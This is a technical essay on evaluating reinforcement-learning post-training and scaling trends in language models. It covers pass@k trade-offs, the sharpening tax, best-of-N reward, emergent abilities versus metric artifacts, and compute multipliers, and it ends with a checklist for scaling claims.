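Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that current RL makes models more reliable on problems they could already solve but doesn't teach them to solve new ones. They compared models before and after RL on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models scored higher at small k, but the base models overtook them at large k. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. During one RL run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

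Several checks supported this interpretation. The base model also solved almost all of the AIME 2024 problems that its trained version solved. Raising the trained model's temperature to match the randomness of the base model's outputs improved its pass@k slightly but didn't close the gap. In contrast, training a model on solutions written by a stronger model raised its whole pass@k curve.

One objection is that large k rewards lucky answers. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a pass@1 of 0.1% but a pass@1024 of 64%. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that base models often reach correct answers through faulty reasoning. They propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes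 before its answer, are correct. On this metric, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with RL beat its base model at every K up to 1,024.

Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that the models solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model had one for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had one for 5 of 6, leaving out one ambiguous case, and the trained model for 4 of 6. These samples are small, especially on AIME, where guessing is a greater concern. The base models also caught up on coding, which is stronger evidence because a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

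CoT-Pass@K relies on a judge to check the reasoning, and a large K magnifies the judge's rare errors just as it magnifies lucky guesses. If a model reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning in 2% of attempts, and the judge misses the fault 5% of the time, the false success rate is 0.1%. At K = 1,024, the problem again has a 64% chance of counting as solved. Wen and colleagues used a language model with 8 billion parameters as the judge and checked its reliability by hand, but fitting a scaling law would require knowing its false-positive rate on hard problems in particular.

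They also prove that RL tends to make correct reasoning more likely if correct reasoning leads to right answers more often than incorrect reasoning does. The proof only applies to prompts where the model's responses receive different rewards, so it can't show that RL helps with problems the model never solves during training.

Prompts and length limits can also determine which model appears to have broader coverage. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) found large gains in CoT-Pass@K when the base and trained models both used a prompt template that suppressed the base model's usual reasoning. When the base model used its normal reasoning template, its pass@256 on difficult mathematics problems was within 0.4 percentage points of the trained model's, so most of the apparent gain in coverage had come from the template.

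In *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (2026), RL lowered pass@256 from 51.2% to 48.3% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters but raised it slightly, from 63.3% to 64.2%, for one with 4 billion. However, 21.6% of the larger base model's responses ran past the length limit, compared with 1.2% after RL. The larger model may have avoided a drop partly because it finished more of its answers after RL. Adding instructions to the prompt raised the smaller base model's pass@256 by 3 points and lowered the larger one's by 7.5, so the prompt changed pass@256 at least as much as RL did.

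Cheng and colleagues found that whether RL raises or lowers pass@1024 depends on the task, the training data and the base model. Pass@1024 often fell as pass@1 rose, especially in mathematics. An exception was the planning task BoxNet, where Qwen3-14B improved on both. The base model scored 3.8% on pass@1 and 34% on pass@1024 there, so its successes were concentrated on a minority of the problems. If it had solved every problem 3.8% of the time, its pass@1024 would have been practically 100%. Many problems had almost no successes, so RL had more room to raise pass@1024 than to lower it. Gemma-3-12B also improved its pass@1024 on BoxNet, although its pass@1 fell. On the coding benchmark CodeContests, Qwen's pass@1024 rose or fell depending on whether the training data included coding problems.

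The researchers also sampled 16 responses per question from the Qwen model before and after RL on mathematics, and compared the strategies used. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that didn't appear in the base model's 16 responses to the same question. Sixteen responses are too few to show that a strategy was new, since the base model might use it once in a hundred tries.

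*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) uses "pass@k inversion" to describe a rise in pass@1 accompanied by a fall in pass@k. It argues that a model does better on easy prompts by concentrating on its most likely answer, but needs varied attempts on prompts at the edge of its ability. The evidence supports the claim that RL often causes this inversion at practical values of k, particularly in mathematics. The stronger claim, that RL can't make a model solve anything new, is harder to test with pass@k, because a model that solves a problem once in a million attempts will almost always score zero on it at k = 1,024.

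### Summarizing the trade-off as a sharpening tax

Oh, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, extended the comparison to agents that call software tools over several turns. Their benchmarks check intermediate actions, so lucky answers are less of a problem. They compared 14 pairs of base and post-trained models on three benchmarks with up to 128 attempts per task. To summarize each pass@k curve, they add up how far it still has to rise at each point:

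A(K) = sum of [pass@K − pass@k] for k from 1 to K − 1

S(K) = A(K)/[(K − 1)(1 − pass@1)]

Dividing by 1 − pass@1 adjusts for how much room the model had to improve and keeps S between 0 and 1. The sharpening tax is the base model's S minus the post-trained model's S. At K = 128, it was positive in 36 of 42 cases.

A positive tax means that extra attempts help the post-trained model less than they help the base model, but the post-trained model's coverage isn't necessarily lower. Suppose the base model solves each task on 20% of attempts, while the post-trained model always solves 60% of the tasks and never solves the rest.

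| | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | S(4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 36% | 49% | 59% | 0.30 |
| Post-trained model | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |

The tax at K = 4 is 0.30, although the post-trained model is ahead at every k in the table. A team should therefore publish the pass@k curves alongside the tax.

Coverage fell in many of the real comparisons. On WebShop, a simulated online store, Gemma 4 31B solved 87.6% of tasks at least once in 128 attempts before post-training and 56.0% after it. The share of tasks it solved on every attempt rose from 0% to 26%. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma base model needed more than 128 attempts to catch up with its post-trained version, while the 31-billion one needed about 3.

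The comparison includes some differences besides post-training. Oh and colleagues gave the base models a simple prompt and more forgiving rules for tool calls, without which the base models did much worse on two of the benchmarks. They used the standard set-up for the post-trained models, because these changes lowered those models' scores, and turned off their optional reasoning mode. The models' developers also don't fully disclose their training recipes, so the results can't separate the effect of RL from that of SFT or preference optimization.

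### Best-of-N reward as a continuous version

When responses receive scores instead of a pass or fail, the counterpart of pass@k is the expected highest score among N samples. Wang and Ying (2026), in *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?*, write it as

best-of-N reward = ∫₀¹ Q(u)·N·u^(N−1) du

Here Q(u) is the reward at quantile u, so Q(0.9) is the score that 90% of samples don't exceed. Every quantile has the same weight at N = 1, but at N = 128 half of the weight is on the top 0.5% of samples. If the reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the integral becomes 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is pass@N. The estimator also generalizes. Wang and Ying generate 128 samples per prompt and average the highest reward over every set of N samples.

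One result comes from image generators rather than language models. On GenEval2, which tests whether an image contains the requested combination of objects, ordinary RL improved single samples but lost its advantage between 16 and 32 samples.

| Model | N = 1 | N = 16 | N = 32 | N = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.180 | 0.498 | 0.568 | 0.685 |
| After RL on single-sample reward | 0.235 | 0.507 | 0.566 | 0.666 |
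| After RL on a mixture of best-of-k rewards | 0.229 | 0.533 | 0.596 | 0.700 |

On a test of rendering text in images, the trained models' lead shrank but remained positive. On a test of human preference, it stayed about the same. The quantiles explain all three patterns. RL lowered the highest rewards on GenEval2, raised them only slightly on text rendering, and raised them about as much as typical rewards on human preference. Training on a mixture of best-of-k rewards avoided the reversal on GenEval2 and kept the model ahead throughout (last row of the table).

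Unlike Gao and colleagues in their best-of-n experiments, Wang and Ying use the same reward for selection and scoring, so the expected score can never fall as N grows. The curve shows what the generator can produce according to that reward, but it can't be used to detect when the reward is wrong.

Measuring best-of-N reward directly takes at least N samples per prompt. *What should post-training optimize?* (Li, Qian and Mou, 2026) estimates it from fewer samples by assuming that the upper tail of the rewards follows a normal distribution. The estimate is the average of the top-scoring fraction of rewards plus a multiple of the standard deviation of those rewards, where the multiple grows with N. The assumption would fail for a reward with a maximum score, because the estimate would exceed that maximum when N is large enough.

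### Pass@k before RL as a predictor of pass@1 after it

Pass@k can also help a team choose which SFT model to train further with RL. GRPO, a common RL algorithm, generates a group of responses to each prompt and learns from the differences in their rewards. If every response fails, the model learns nothing from that prompt. With groups of 16, a model that solves a problem 5% of the time has at least one success in 56% of groups, which is its pass@16 on that problem.

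Kang and colleagues tested pass@64 as a predictor by running RL on many SFT versions of two models. In one set of experiments, they varied the amount of SFT data and the number of passes through it. In the other, they varied which examples they used, such as the shortest or longest solutions. The table shows the rank correlation between each predictor and average pass@1 after RL on seven mathematics benchmarks.

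| What varied in SFT | Model | Pass@1 before RL | Pass@64 before RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of data and passes | Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Amount of data and passes | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama 3 8B | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.70 | 0.98 |

Training on the shortest solutions, for example, raised pass@1 quickly during SFT but led to a lower score after RL. A team that fits its SFT scaling curve to pass@1 could therefore choose data that makes the final model worse.

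Pass@64 predicted the score itself less reliably. When the choice of examples varied, it explained 92% of the variation in final scores for Llama and 98% for Mistral. When the amount of data varied, it explained 87% for Llama but only 57% for Mistral, where loss on held-out examples explained 79%. That loss is only comparable between models trained on the same kind of data, so it couldn't be used to predict scores when the choice of examples varied.

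A high pass@k before RL doesn't mean that RL will raise pass@1 to that level. Yue and colleagues compared pass@1 after RL with the base model's pass@256 and found a gap of more than 40 percentage points for all six algorithms they tried. Kang and colleagues' predictor needs only a consistent relationship between pass@k before RL and pass@1 after it, which a team can calibrate by running RL on a few of its SFT models. Measuring pass@k takes a lot of compute, since they generated 256 responses per problem, but a single one of their RL runs took up to five days. The measurement also isn't always useful. Their Qwen3 models reached nearly the same score after RL regardless of their SFT, so there were almost no differences to predict.

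## Testing whether a trend comes from the metric

The invented example below shows one steady trend in four metrics. Each step multiplies training compute by ten and adds 1 to the log-odds of solving a problem. All problems are equally hard, and attempts are independent. The last column is the probability of completing a task that requires five successes in a row.

| Step | Log-odds | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Five in a row |
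|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 0.05 | 0.54 | below 0.001 |
| 2 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.87 | below 0.001 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.27 | 0.99 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

The log-odds rise steadily. Pass@1 rises increasingly fast until step 4 and then slows down, pass@16 is almost at its limit by step 3, and the rate of five successes in a row stays below 0.04 through step 4 and then jumps. All of these readings are correct, because each column is an increasing function of the others.

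Pass@16 and five in a row would still lead a team to different decisions. A team with results only up to step 4 would probably stop training if it used pass@16, because the benchmark would look solved. If it used five in a row, it might give up, because the score would still be near zero and a least-squares line through the four points predicts only 5% at step 7. The true figure at step 7 is 78%.

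### A gain that shrinks, holds or grows

The same problem affects claims that a method helps large models less than small ones. Suppose a method raises a small model's accuracy from 50% to 60% and a large model's from 90% to 93%.

| Measure of the gain | Small model | Large model | With scale, the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 10 | 3 | Shrinks |
| Log-odds | 0.41 | 0.39 | Barely changes |
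| Share of errors removed | 20% | 30% | Grows |

The claim that the benefit fades at scale is therefore incomplete without a unit. Percentage points suit a team that wants to know how many more answers will be correct. The method adds 100 correct answers per thousand for the small model and 30 for the large one. But if an agent has to work without supervision until it makes a mistake, the average number of tasks per mistake matters more, and it rises from 2 to 2.5 for the small model and from 10 to about 14 for the large one.

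Some claims that a method's benefit shrinks as models grow hold under any increasing transform of the metric. One case is when the method helps the small model and harms the large one, because no such transform can reverse the sign of either effect. Another is when the large model's gain lies within the small model's, for example when the large model improves from 52% to 55% and the small model from 50% to 60%.

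*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) provides a test of whether a trend comes from the metric. The study applied several post-training methods to Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes and measured their accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of school math problems. The table compares the gains at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. SimPO is a variant of DPO that drops the comparison with the starting model and adjusts for response length.

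| Method | Gain in points, 1.5B and 7B | Gain in log-odds, 1.5B and 7B | Errors removed, 1.5B and 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 23.2 and 0.6 | 0.97 and 0.03 | 34% and 2% |
| DPO | 17.9 and 8.0 | 0.76 and 0.50 | 26% and 33% |
| SimPO | 7.5 and 10.0 | 0.33 and 0.66 | 11% and 41% |

The benefit of SFT almost disappears on all three scales. A scale could reverse this trend only if it made the gap between 75.8% and 76.4% larger than the gap between 31% and 54%. It is much less certain that DPO's benefit shrinks, because its gain falls by more than half in percentage points but grows as a share of errors. The gain from SimPO grows on all three scales.

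These results may not be due to size alone, because Li trained the 7-billion-parameter models with LoRA, which updates a small set of added weights, and the 1.5-billion-parameter models by updating all their weights. At 3 billion parameters, the two methods gave nearly the same accuracy after SFT (18.0% and 18.4%), which makes LoRA an unlikely explanation but doesn't rule it out at 7 billion.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

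The best-known argument about trends and metrics concerns emergent abilities. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) takes the usual definition from a 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues. An ability is emergent if small models lack it, larger ones have it, and extrapolating from the small ones would not have predicted it. In one well-known example, accuracy on three-digit addition was 1% with 6 billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion. Accuracy rose at a rate of 21 percentage points per tenfold increase in size over the first interval and 64 over the second. In log-odds, the rate fell from 6.4 to 3.4, so even the claim that progress sped up depends on whether accuracy is measured in percentage points or log-odds.

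Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most reported jumps come from the metric. If each token is right with probability p, an answer of L tokens is entirely right with probability of about p^L, as in the "five in a row" column. The expected number of wrong tokens is about L(1 − p), which falls smoothly as p rises.

The researchers tested this on models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. On two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, accuracy seemed to jump. When they rescored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of tokens one must change to correct the answer, the improvement was gradual. They also generated more test problems and found that even the small models scored above chance. A short test can easily miss such low success rates. At step 3 of the opening example, the true success rate on five in a row is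 0.14%, and a test with 100 tasks would show no successes 87% of the time.

On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics. One requires an exact match with the target text, and the other gives credit only if the model ranks the correct option first. That share would be more informative alongside the share of all tasks that use those metrics. The researchers also showed more directly that the choice of metric can create a jump. They trained small networks to reconstruct images, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks got larger. When they instead counted the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, an ability seemed to appear suddenly.

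Berti and colleagues dispute parts of this case. They argue that edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic because answering 2724 instead of 9724 counts as one wrong token, although the answer is off by 7,000. They also object that the plots with extra test data use a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% look gentle. Both objections are fair, but they don't restore the original claim, because if a jump is visible on one axis and not on another, neither plot alone can show that the model changed abruptly.

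A threshold that remains under a continuous metric is stronger evidence that the trend doesn't come from the metric. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them throughout pretraining. On MMLU, a four-choice exam benchmark, accuracy stayed near the 25% expected from guessing until pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. The threshold was the same for all three sizes. It also remained when they measured the probability the model gave to the correct option, which can rise before the model's first choice changes.

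Du and colleagues also used the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the truth, summed over the options. The score improved before the threshold, but they don't count this as progress because a model can improve its score without learning anything about which answer is right. On four-option questions, a model that always puts all its probability on option A scores 1.5 on average, where lower is better, while one that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Only scores below 0.75 therefore count as evidence of ability. By this test, only the largest model appeared to beat guessing on the four BIG-Bench tasks for which Schaeffer and colleagues had reported smooth Brier scores. Du and colleagues had to infer how those scores had been normalized, so this reanalysis is less certain than their own experiments.

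No increasing transform of accuracy can remove this kind of threshold, because a flat score stays flat after the transform. MMLU has 14,042 questions, so sampling error is only about 0.4 percentage points, and any rise it hides would have to be small. But accuracy climbed gradually after the threshold, so the result supports the part of the definition about unpredictability more than the part about sudden jumps.

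A third explanation is that training is partly random. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, 2025) trained hundreds of small models on addition, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. They trained the models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one that had learned to handle longer numbers and one that had not. As size increased, the share of successful runs rose gradually, while the most common score jumped.

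The researchers found the same split in a language model with 0.5 billion parameters. They reset its last attention layer and its output layer, then retrained it with 80 seeds on a mixture containing 10% MMLU questions. Some runs scored near 0% because they never learned the answer format, and others scored 25% or more. The two clusters were still there when the researchers measured a continuous loss. All runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter version scored around or above 25%.

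This matters for any scaling fit with one run per scale. Suppose the chance that a run succeeds is 10%, 40%, 60% and 90% at four successive scales. A series with one run at each scale has a 68% chance of showing a single clean jump, which can come at any of three places, and a 28% chance of falling at some point as scale increases. The average over many seeds would rise steadily, although no run would score close to it.

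*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) connects such jumps to a change inside the model. The study used ten seeds for each of five Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. Abilities appeared suddenly, at random points in training, when a model learned the attention patterns that determine which earlier tokens it draws on for a task. Seeing this happen inside the model is better evidence of an abrupt change than the shape of an accuracy curve.

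Other work in the survey by Berti and colleagues gives mixed evidence on whether sharp transitions come from the metric. Gu and colleagues found sharp transitions in how models learn facts from a mixed dataset, and these were still visible in validation loss. Sun and Wang found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks when they pooled thousands of public models, but pooling can hide jumps that occur at different sizes in different models.

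Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a jump in an all-or-nothing score isn't evidence of a jump in the model's underlying ability, but Du and colleagues and the later studies showed that some thresholds remain under better metrics. Almost all of this evidence comes from pretraining or from small models, so it doesn't show how often RL produces real thresholds. A team would have to check its own runs with a continuous metric, enough test problems and several seeds.

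### What survives a change of scale

Some claims about a curve depend only on the order of its scores, so switching from accuracy to log-odds or the logarithm of the error rate doesn't change whether they are true.

| Claim | Same on every scale? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe A beats recipe B at this compute | Yes | The order of scores doesn't change |
| The curve peaks at this KL divergence | Yes | The highest score stays the highest |
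| A overtakes B at this compute | Yes | Equal scores stay equal |
| B needs three times A's compute to reach 60% | Yes | The same runs reach the same level |
| Progress is speeding up | No | Distances between scores change |
| A's lead over B is shrinking | Not in general | The two gaps may stretch differently |
| The run is halfway to its ceiling | No | The halfway point moves |

Intrinsic performance relies on the invariance in the fourth row.

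The guarantee holds for the true curve but not for every estimate of it. For example, a win rate and its log-odds peak at the same KL divergence, but fitting the same formula to both can put the peaks at different KL divergences. The guarantee also doesn't hold when each problem's score is transformed before averaging, which can change how the checkpoints rank.

### Compute multipliers and slopes

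In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, an essay from October 2025, Ord compares training a reasoning model longer with RL to letting it write a longer chain of thought when it answers, which uses more inference compute. Ord uses the charts OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. On the AIME mathematics competition, accuracy rose from roughly 20% to 80% with 100 times as much inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times as much RL compute. Ord concludes that RL would need 10,000 times as much compute to go from 20% to 80%.

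The factor of 100 for inference comes from two scores on the chart, so it would be the same if OpenAI had plotted log-odds. The factor of 10,000 for RL comes from extending a slope beyond the scores on the RL chart, so it depends on which scale the line is straight on. Ord checks it against a later chart that covers both o1 and its successor, o3, on another version of AIME. The table gives the RL multiplier each chart implies for going from 20% to 80%.

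| Observed gain from RL | If accuracy follows a straight line | If log-odds follow a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 33% to 66% with 100 times the compute | 4,300 | 11,000 |
| 26% to 88% with 10,000 times the compute | 7,400 | 4,500 |

All four estimates are far above 100, so Ord's qualitative conclusion holds, but the 10,000 figure is uncertain by about a factor of two. The comparison is much more stable within the range that both o1 charts cover, where the rise from 33% to 66% took 100 times as much RL compute. For inference compute, the same rise took about 13 times as much if we fit a line to accuracy and 10 times as much if we fit one to log-odds.

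Transforming the score also preserves the ratio of two slopes if both are measured at the same score, because the transform multiplies both by the same factor. Ord observes that the RL slope is almost exactly half the inference slope. This ratio is safer to rely on than either slope alone, since a slope of 15 points per tenfold increase in compute can't continue past 100%.

Ord also compares models by the number of tokens they need to reach the same score. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, and GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, o3 needed about three times as many tokens as GPT-5. This multiplier doesn't depend on the scale of the score either. But to relate it to training, Ord had to assume that GPT-5 used ten times as much RL compute as o3, because OpenAI has not disclosed the actual ratio.

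Ord estimates that a gain comparable to the step from one GPT generation to the next would take a million times as much RL compute. His figure combines the two-to-one ratio from AIME with rough estimates that 100 times more training compute improves performance as much as 1,000 times more inference compute. This assumes that the ratio holds far beyond the measured range and for abilities other than competition mathematics. It also treats the RL recipe as fixed, but Khatri and colleagues found that changing the recipe can raise both efficiency and the performance ceiling.

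### When two metrics measure different things

All these guarantees require each metric to be an increasing function of the other. Training reward and validation accuracy usually don't meet this condition, because two checkpoints with the same reward can have different accuracies. The same problem can arise with scores from two judges that weigh qualities differently, or with pass@1 and pass@k on problems of mixed difficulty. A team can check by plotting one metric against the other for all its checkpoints. If the points follow a single rising curve, switching metrics changes only the distances between scores. If they scatter more than noise would explain, switching can change rankings, peaks and compute multipliers.

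Verma's (2026) guide *What Broke & Why* (full title *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*) describes an experiment that compared five ways of running RL on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. The comparison had two winners. One method, GSPO, changes how the training update weighs each response. Another, COMBO, adds a measure that keeps the model from relying on too few of its parts.

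| Metric | Winner | Result for COMBO |
|---|---|---|
| Highest training reward | GSPO, at 0.617 | Fourth of five |
| Validation accuracy at the same step | COMBO | 51% at step 40, 65% at step 70 |

Part of this disagreement is an artifact. The reward ranking used a COMBO log that broke off near step 49, so COMBO had fewer steps in which to reach a high maximum. Verma is also inconsistent about the validation scores: one chapter lists them up to step 80, and another says the later ones were never recorded. The example is therefore weak evidence about which method is better. The guide mentions a clearer case, in which training reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, a difference that no increasing transform of the reward could produce.

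Two ways of marking the same answers can be different metrics. In Li's experiments, SimPO had the lowest accuracy of the five main offline methods at 1.5 billion parameters but the highest at 7 billion, where it led SFT by 85.8% to 76.4%. Under the scoring used for those figures, the answer had to be in a specified format. With a more flexible rule for finding the answer, SimPO falls 4.9 points to about 80.9% and SFT rises 3.9 points to about 80.3%, so most of SimPO's lead came from formatting.

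The rule for marking answers also distorts the scaling curve. Before the added training, accuracy under strict matching is 31% at 1.5 billion parameters, 11% at 3 billion and 76% at 7 billion. Under flexible matching, the 3-billion-parameter model scores 63%, so its apparent collapse is mostly a failure to follow the answer format.

A change in ranking can also come from chance. Li also reports that the order of the methods changed on MATH, a harder mathematics benchmark, but all five methods scored within 0.54 points of one another. With 5,000 problems, each score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the new order may be due to chance.

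### A checklist for scaling claims

1. Fix the metric before the runs. The team should write down the main metric, the problem set, the marking rule and the compute budget, and report every metric for every method. If it uses a judge, it should also set aside anchors. The sign of failure is a headline metric that doesn't appear in the plan, or a different metric for each method.

2. Fit at least two metrics. One should be a transform of the main metric, such as log-odds, and the other a different quantity, such as accuracy on a public benchmark. If a claim about acceleration or fading changes under the transform, it depends on the scale. If the ranking changes with the second quantity, the methods are good at different things, and the team should report both results.

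3. Hold out the largest scales. The team should fit the smaller runs and record its forecast before looking at the larger ones. A bad choice of curve or scale shows as errors that all have the same sign and grow with compute. In the opening example, the line fitted to five in a row would fall further behind at each of steps 5, 6 and 7.

4. Compare rival curves. A team should fit at least one curve that levels off and one that doesn't. If both match the data but give different forecasts for the target run, the data can't identify the ceiling, and the team should publish the range of forecasts.

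5. Report the floor, the ceiling and the noise. The floor is the score from guessing, and the ceiling should allow for faulty answer keys. Small models that all score exactly zero suggest that the test is too short to measure them. A ranking that changes with more problems was probably noise, as happened in Verma's project when an evaluation grew from 36 samples to 500. Repeated seeds can also reveal problems. Two clusters of results mean that the average describes no typical run, while identical results may mean that the seed isn't working. Li found a bug of this kind, which had removed all variation between seeds in most of the training methods.

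6. State the claim on the scale where the team tested it. "The gain fell from 10 percentage points to 3" is a claim that others can check, while "the benefit fades at scale" leaves out the unit. For a compute multiplier, the team should name the two scores it connects. If either score lies outside the measured range, the multiplier is a forecast and depends on the fitted curve.
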